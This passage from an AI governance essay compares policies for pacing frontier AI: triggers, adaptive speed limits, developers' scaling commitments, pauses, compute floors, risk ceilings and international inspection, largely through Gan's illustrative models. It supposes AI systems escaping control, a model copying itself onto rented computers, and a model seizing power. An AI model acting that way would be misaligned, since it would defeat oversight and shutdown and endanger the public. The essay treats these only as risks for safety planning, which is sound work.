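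Flood planners have a similar problem. Haasnoot and colleagues note that peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a change in climate is very hard to detect from them. Land use, population and sea level change gradually and are easier to follow. In AI, spending on computing power also changes gradually, but it is a weaker indicator of danger than attempts by AI systems to escape control, which are rare and irregular.

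### A speed limit that adapts

Under a trigger policy, a company can usually go at full speed until it reaches a threshold, and then must change suddenly. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), two MIT economists, study a limit that always applies and changes as people learn more about the technology. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, which it cannot later scale back down, and a regulator can tax or restrict it. Scaling up may benefit or harm society, and people learn which partly by scaling up and partly by waiting.

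At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it were in control and knew only what it knows now. The company can choose any level below the cap without paying anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other tax or restriction in their model gives society a higher expected benefit in the worst case across everything the company might know and want.

An invented example shows why. A further step in AI brings society 10 points of benefit if the technology is good and 10 points of harm if it is bad. The company would receive all of the benefit but bear only half of the harm. The regulator puts the chance that the technology is good at 60 per cent. The step is therefore worth 6 − 4 = 2 points to society on average, so the regulator sets the cap high enough to permit it.

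If the company knows no more than the regulator, it takes the step and society gets its 2 points. A company that knows more might hold back, but only if it thought the chance of a good technology was below one in three. Society would want it to stop at anything below one in two, so whenever the company chooses to go slower than the cap, society is better off too. Society therefore never gets less than 2 points, and it gets 6 if the company is fully informed.

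A tax can do worse because the regulator may not know how much the company stands to gain. Suppose the regulator sets the tax on the step at 2 points, the average harm that the company would otherwise ignore. If the company's gains and losses were only a tenth of society's, it would expect to make 0.2 points from the step. It would then refuse to pay the tax, and society would lose a step worth taking.

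The proof needs several assumptions:

- the company is at least as willing to take risks as society, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm
- the company knows everything the regulator knows
- the regulator can observe how far the company has scaled up and can enforce the cap
- nobody can reverse the scaling
- there is only one company

AI fits some of these better than others. A developer can withdraw an AI system from its own servers, but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. The model also leaves out competition, so it does not show whether one country should limit its AI companies while another country's companies advance quickly. The company in the model slows down only because of what it learns about the technology, whereas a real company might slow down because it had run out of money, which would not necessarily benefit anyone else.

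"Worst case" also has a narrower meaning here than in maximin. The guarantee holds whatever the company might know or want, but the regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is good. If one minister puts that probability at 60 per cent and another at 40, the first would permit the step and the second would forbid it. The theorem gives no way to choose between the two estimates, so it solves the problem of a secretive company but does not remove deep uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

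A regulator has reason to abandon a rule if it reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches such a point. Among rules with the best worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent one, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. The cap can still move when the regulator learns something, but only in ways the rule already allows for.

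Koh and Sanguanmoo also include safety research in their framework by letting a bad technology become good over time. It improves more slowly if companies have already scaled it up a long way. A cap then gives researchers time to both discover and fix the problem, and the result still holds. Companies and governments have made their own proposals for pacing AI, which raise the question of how much a slower pace reduces risk.

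### Developers' if-then commitments

Several AI developers have adopted triggers called if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, it will have stated safeguards in place or stop. Anthropic published an early version, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

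Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

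Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a roadmap for safety work, risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July. According to its change log, a version issued in April let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This strengthens the checks on the company's judgment, but a reviewer who finds a serious danger has less to enforce than under a rule that required a pause.

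Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no developer's promises are worth anything. Anthropic's defenders can reply that an adaptive plan is supposed to change, including in response to what rivals do.

The Environment Agency moved its deadlines after a scheduled review of the evidence about the estuary and its defences, whereas Anthropic's stated reasons for its change were about competition and regulation, neither of which makes a powerful model safer. If rivals' conduct can cancel a pause, a company should write that condition into the commitment at the start and say how far ahead the rivals would have to be, so that governments can see in advance that the promise depends on what rivals do.

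OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, so a leading developer can pause work without waiting for a law. A pause also needs a condition for ending it. If a company decides when to restart only after it has stopped, each week of lost income gives it a reason to accept weaker evidence of safety. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend that planners prepare later steps in advance, including actions to take advantage of good news. A developer could likewise publish in advance the tests its safeguards must pass before it resumes, and name an outsider to judge the results.

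The same pressure applies to every trigger. A company can easily promise to stop at a distant threshold, but when it gets there it has a lot to lose by stopping, and it can usually find a reason why the threshold was in the wrong place. Sometimes the reason will be good, because early thresholds are guesses. An outside body that can move the trigger but gains nothing from moving it is better placed to judge the company's reason. More gradual responses would also help, since a company has less to gain from avoiding a 20 per cent slowdown than a complete halt.

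### When other people have to act

Isaak Mengesha argues in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that good triggers are not enough, because developers have planned mostly for prevention and mostly on their own. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented computers but is not capable enough to improve itself. Its developer can shut down the original, but only the cloud companies can switch off the rented machines, and the operators of power grids and hospitals need to know whether to disconnect their systems. If these organisations have never compared plans, they will have to start coordinating during the emergency. Responsibility is similarly divided on the Thames, where the Environment Agency owns only 12 per cent of the estuary's flood defences.

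Part of the argument rests on experiments in which players contribute to a shared fund to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they do not know how much they need to contribute, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it and understand the stakes. According to Mengesha, each player expects the others to give less and so gives less too. AI companies do not know where the dangerous threshold is either, or what their competitors would do on reaching it.

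His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant crisis, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and update the library after drills and real incidents. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

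Other fields already use parts of this approach. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a standard scale for classifying accidents, so nobody has to negotiate what a warning means during a crisis. AI incidents are harder to classify, and governments would have to create the institutions to handle them before a disaster, whereas they usually create such institutions in response to one.

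Mengesha also explains why companies would resist. Vague commitments keep their options open with regulators and rivals, while publishing a trigger reveals what they are willing to sacrifice. False alarms damage trust in the system and create pressure to relax it. Indicators also need constant work, or monitoring declines into an occasional check-in. And a company that slows down bears the whole loss itself, even though everyone benefits.

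The registry has not been tried, and its incentives look less convincing than its diagnosis of the problem. A bond changes a company's behaviour only if losing it would cost more than keeping the promise. If a six-month pause would cost a developer $20 billion, the developer would save money by ignoring the trigger and forfeiting a $1 billion bond. Filing plans would still be useful without any penalty. If a developer's plan relied on a cloud company cutting off a customer within an hour, and the cloud company's plan allowed two days, both could discover the problem before it mattered.

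### RAND's Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States keep its options open without trying either to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. The RAND paper draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A rival that reached AGI first would then have less to gain from attacking, and American leaders would have less reason to rush.

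In adaptive planning, these are hedging actions, worth taking before anyone knows which future will arrive. They do not depend on a forecast of when AGI will come, and they could make a later slowdown less frightening because falling behind would do less harm. But the strategy addresses conflict between states, so a government that adopted it would still need triggers for other dangers, such as an AI system that its own developers can no longer control.

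## What the models say about pausing, slowing and funding safety

A government that sets triggers also has to choose what to do when one is met. The main proposals for pacing AI differ in which work they slow and in what companies do with the computing power this frees up. In the models published so far, these differences matter more than the length of the delay.

### The proposals

The AI Futures Project has suggested four options for pacing American developers, which Gan sets out as follows:

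- a temporary pause on improving frontier systems, during which all compute serves customers
- compute floors, which reserve minimum shares of a company's compute, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research
- a lag on the AI systems that companies use for their own research, for example nine months
- a risk ceiling, for example 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors judging the risk

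Enforcing the first three requires inspectors to see how a company uses its compute and models, while enforcing the ceiling requires them to measure the danger itself.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wants developers to spend the extra year or two on alignment, testing and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). He thinks today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. His argument suggests a variant of the pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research instead of to serving customers.

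The AI Futures Project also has an international proposal called Plan A, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would happen only in audited clusters.

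Most of the numbers for these policies come from three single-author preprints by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and says he checked all the output. All three papers use his model of state hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge and start from the same 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, so their results are judgment-based illustrations, not estimates.

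### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Suppose a regulator promises to keep risk below a ceiling and to delay no capability milestone by more than 12 months. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan's first paper shows that whether any regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a combined hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies. Just running the final system without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard 57 times as high, so research has to halve the hazard 5.84 times. If the company uses every chip for safety research, and that research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.94 months. The company then needs at least 17.2 months of research, and it has 30, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 of permitted delay. No policy can keep both promises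 unless research is at least 0.57 times (17.2 / 30) as productive as Gan assumes.

That margin is thin, given that the assumed productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would lower the risk to 40 per cent. If the guess had been 60 per cent, even a company using all its chips for safety would need more than 30 months to meet this ceiling.

The 0.57 is also only a necessary condition, because a company that puts every chip into safety never develops anything. Gan's "learn then replay" policy gets fairly close to it:

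1. For 12 months the company puts all its compute into safety research, and its best system gets no more capable.
2. By the end of the year its compute has quadrupled.
3. It then follows the full-speed development path exactly, a year late. At full speed this took half of its compute. The same amount is now only an eighth of the total.
4. The other seven-eighths go to safety research until the final system arrives in month 30.

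The policy achieves both promised results if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether it does. The probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent at 0.69 and 2 per cent at the full assumed productivity, compared with 75 per cent if development continues at full speed.

Gan estimates that customers would lose 13 per cent of the services they would otherwise receive over five years. This figure makes the policy sound easier than it is, because customers would get nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss looks small only because services grow so fast that most of the total comes later. Gan measures services by their value to customers and leaves out company finances, so the paper doesn't address who would pay for two and a half years without sales.

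Better evidence would reduce the loss of services needed to keep the promises. If a regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, it could let the company learn for 7.5 months, then leave customers 39 per cent of compute while development resumes. The risk would be 8 per cent and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 per cent, though customers would still lose about half of the first two years' services.

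The ceiling alone guarantees very little. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. Learn then replay does well because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

Learn then replay also depends on early lessons staying useful. If half of what researchers learn goes out of date between the first system and the last, it exceeds the ceiling unless productivity is at least 1.07 times the assumed value.

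### The four options under one deadline

To compare the AI Futures Project's options fairly, Gan tuned each one so that its longest delay to any milestone was 12 months. Compute floors lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 16 per cent, and a pause that gives the freed compute to safety lowers it to 20 per cent. If the pause gives the freed compute to customers instead, the probability falls only to 63 per cent. The ceiling lowers it only to 64.5 per cent and the research lag to 68 per cent.

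The two options that do well put much more compute into safety early. Gan's floors raise the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent and cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent. The ceiling has no effect for the first 13 months because the hazard is below it. It then slows the company just when the systems in use are most dangerous, which adds state hazard. The lag also slows the company mainly in the later stages.

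The ceiling performs poorly partly because Gan's simulated company slows down only when it must. A company that prepared by learning first could meet the same ceiling at a risk of 8 per cent or less. A regulator that prefers a ceiling should therefore care about what companies do in the months before it starts to constrain them.

When nobody knows how productive safety research is, floors and pauses fix the dates of development but leave the danger uncertain, while a ceiling fixes the danger by letting the dates change. The ceiling delays development by 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive, so a government worried about a rival would probably abandon it.

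Gan repeated the comparison for ten versions of safety research, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 per cent and the delay at 12 months each time. Floors lowered the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from raising the risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74. The ceiling was the best option in the version where safety research speeds up as compute grows, which makes later research worth waiting for.

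If safety research achieves nothing, floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and the lag raises it by 17. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by about 5 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company spends less time at each dangerous level after it resumes. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

Many critics of pauses fear this rush, which they call a compute overhang. The AI Futures Project itself warns that compute left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. In Gan's model, the rush helps because hurried steps are no more dangerous than slow ones. If hurried steps were more dangerous, the rush could add to the risk.

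Amodei's point about better models raises the question of whether to delay the pause until research is more productive. Under Gan's assumptions, higher productivity later on is a weak reason to wait unless early knowledge also goes out of date. A pause at the start is best and lowers the risk to 15 per cent if the company then replays the full-speed path. The start is still best if research becomes three times as productive over the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also goes out of date. The best pause then begins in month 9, but it lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

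### Who should give up the compute

Gan's second paper compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. It caps the loss to customers at 11.5 per cent of the services they would receive during the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

If customers give up a fixed share, safety research can rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent of compute. Every capability still arrives on time, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. For the same sacrifice by customers, a better schedule lowers it to 51 per cent by starting with more than a third of all compute in safety and returning to the usual 5 per cent halfway up the capability range. Customers lose little from early cuts because compute is still scarce and the models are weaker, while early safety knowledge protects almost everything that follows. A much simpler rule, which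 gives safety 26 per cent at first and then switches once to 5 per cent, lowers the probability of catastrophe to 52 per cent.

If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the best schedule lowers it to 14 per cent. In both cases the schedule cuts cumulative hazard by roughly half, so the model predicts a similar proportional benefit even if 75 per cent is far too high.

Taking the compute from capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up, because each percentage point taken delays the final system by about three days. At the allocation Gan examines, a point taken from research removes 25 per cent more hazard than a point taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when development ends.

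Whether customers or research should fund safety depends on the size of that second loss. If customers could use almost all the freed chips at once, customer funding removes about a third more hazard than research funding for each unit of service lost. If the freed chips can't serve customers, perhaps because they sit in data centres built for training, research funding is better by about the same margin. The two break even when customers can use 63.5 per cent of all compute after development ends.

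Several other assumptions move that point:

- With a larger safety budget, each further cut hurts customers more. Once the permitted loss passes about 30 per cent of services, capability research should pay as well, whatever customers can use later.
- If capability research already takes more than 64 per cent of compute, slowing it costs little time, and it should pay.
- If the value of extra services falls off faster than Gan assumes, capability research should pay. If it falls off more slowly, customers should.

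The available evidence leans towards capability research as the source of funds for safety. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This is above the 64 per cent switching point, though it includes free users and the company's internal use. The 2025 figure was at least 62 per cent, just below that point. Short-run estimates of how customers respond to prices also suggest that the value of extra services falls quickly. The headline cut from 75 to 51 per cent assumes that the funds come from customers, which may be wrong for a company like Anthropic.

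A rule of this kind would be hard to enforce. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026, but the estimate relied on best-effort labels. Some safety research also advances capability. If inspectors count such research entirely as safety, a rule can have quite different effects from those the regulator planned. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for auditors but doesn't specify how much compute companies should use for safety.

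### The case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* seems to contradict all of this. By Gan's account, it shows that faster technological progress can lower total risk when stagnation isn't safe.

The argument rests on state hazard, the risk that builds up for as long as humanity remains in a dangerous period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.5 per cent hazard a year. If this takes 100 years, the probability of catastrophe is 39 per cent, but if faster growth shortens it to 50 years, the probability falls to 22 per cent. Growth can also give people more reason to spend on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them as they get richer.

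Gan's model includes the first effect, but safety knowledge can outweigh it. Near the allocation in the second paper, slowing capability research while keeping the safety share unchanged lowers the risk if safety research is at least 16 per cent as productive as assumed, and raises it otherwise. Bostrom's result on when to launch superintelligence has a similar condition, since waiting is worthwhile only while research reduces the danger fast enough.

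Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what a government can do in each model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that can grow faster or slower. In Gan's model, a regulator can slow capability research while speeding up safety research. A government that can really move compute from capability research to safety research can therefore accept Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument and still favour pacing, but their argument is a serious warning for a government that can only slow everything down.

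Two models of how society adopts a risky technology differ on how people learn about its risks. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), as Gans summarises it, people learn about the risks as time passes, so gradual adoption is best. In Gans's *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit allows for both kinds of learning.

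For AI, the answer probably depends on the kind of danger. Millions of users can reveal that a model gives harmful advice, but they are unlikely to discover that it would seize power given the chance. Gan's pauses also don't force a choice between the two kinds of learning, because existing systems stay in use and companies keep learning from them.

### Races between companies and countries

Models of races explain why developers may neglect safety even if they understand the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early example. Gan describes *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) as a model in which each company chooses once how to divide its resources between speed and safety.

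An invented example shows the incentive to be careless. Two equal companies compete for a prize worth 100 points to the winner and nothing to the loser. A careful winner has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless winner has a 40 per cent chance. A catastrophe leaves both companies with zero. A careless company beats a careful one nine times out of ten. If both are careful, each expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45 points. If one becomes careless, it expects 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54. The other then does better by becoming careless too, and each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30.

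If the losing company got more than 25 points in a world that survives, neither company would gain by being the first to cut corners. RAND's Rideout strategy applies this logic to countries by making it less dangerous to come second. Taxes on risky development may not be enough when developers disagree about how large the risk is, according to work by Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) that Gan cites.

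Gan's third paper models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas left to pick up as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause alone for a year without falling behind, but doing so uses up its entire lead.

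If both countries race, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 per cent, and a 12-month mutual pause lowers it to 27 per cent. The small difference suggests that an agreement is valuable mainly because a mutual pause can last longer. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the probability to 7 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish the race removes the danger for both, for example by intervening to stop the other's programme. If each country has to get through the danger by itself, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent. The follower eventually resumes, and its safety research in the basic version is only half as productive as the leader's.

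A foreign rival also changes the ranking of domestic policies. When the follower races, the risk ceiling and research lag policies lower the leader's risk but raise global risk. Both slow the leader late, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly.

### How long an agreement can last

Each country also has to prefer keeping an agreement to breaking it in secret. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. As Gan says, the national values behind these payoffs aren't based on evidence.

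Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does. With inspections, a country that cheats and is caught in time gets only 1.0, the same payoff as in an open race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and few defence ministries would consider that risk acceptable.

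The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a follower that secretly resumes AI development. Both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so the follower would reach the leader's frozen level sooner. This would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and by month 18.9 they would cost as much as the countries gain by cooperating. After that, neither country has enough reason to keep pausing.

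Matched safety research, which commits the follower to the leader's safety programme, extends the limit to month 25.5 by making cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of inspections extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is also too short for an agreement at the costs Gan assumes.

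Plan A's pause would last 60 months, longer than any of these limits. This doesn't refute Plan A, because the AI Futures Project would start the pause at a much higher level of capability and Gan's inspection costs are invented, but it does point to a weakness that Plan A's designers need to address. Since growing compute drives the problem, a treaty that also limited new chips should hold for longer than one that only froze development.

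The time limit matters only if a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes first. If finishing first is what counts, cheating gives this follower no decisive advantage.

### The policies side by side

The table combines the results of Gan's three papers. The baseline for the first eight rows is a 75 per cent risk at full speed. For the last two, it is an 80 per cent risk if both countries race. All the probabilities are illustrative and based on judgment.

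| Policy | Main assumption | Probability of catastrophe | Cost | What reverses the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Safety gets 5% of compute | 75% | None | Beats floors and the lag if safety research achieves nothing |
| Compute floors | Safety gets 25% of compute, capability research 7.7% | 16% | 12 months' delay | At half the assumed productivity, a pause devoted to safety does slightly better |
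| Pause, freed compute to safety | Early lessons keep their value | 20% | 12 months' delay | A later start is better if lessons fade and research becomes more productive |
| Pause, freed compute to customers | Safety learning continues at half its usual speed | 63% | 12 months' delay | Beats the ceiling only while safety research is fairly weak or does not carry over well |
| Risk ceiling | The company slows only when it must | 64.5% | 12 months' delay | Best of the options, at about 1%, if safety research speeds up as compute grows |
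| Research lag | Companies use models 21 months old for research | 68% | 12 months' delay | Worse than full speed at half the assumed productivity |
| Learn then replay | Research reaches 0.69 of its assumed productivity | 8% | 12 months' delay; 13% of five-year services | Breaks the ceiling if half of early knowledge goes out of date |
| Customers fund safety | Freed chips can serve customers later | 51% | 11.5% of services during development | Capability research should pay if it already uses over 64% of compute |
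| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | The first country to finish ends the danger | 29% | The whole lead | A leader that pauses for longer falls behind |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | The first country to finish ends the danger | 7% | 24 months' delay, plus inspections | Risk is 79% if each country has to get through the danger by itself |

Many of the findings in the ten rows would change together because they rest on shared judgments, though some of these judgments matter less than others. For example, if the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the levels fall, but Gan's 0.57 and 63.5 per cent thresholds do not change, provided that the ceiling and the benefit of regulation shrink in proportion.

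The guess that regulation would lower the risk to 40 per cent has more influence. If the guess were 60 per cent instead, a pause devoted to safety would do better than compute floors, and the risk ceiling would make a catastrophe more likely than it would be at full speed.
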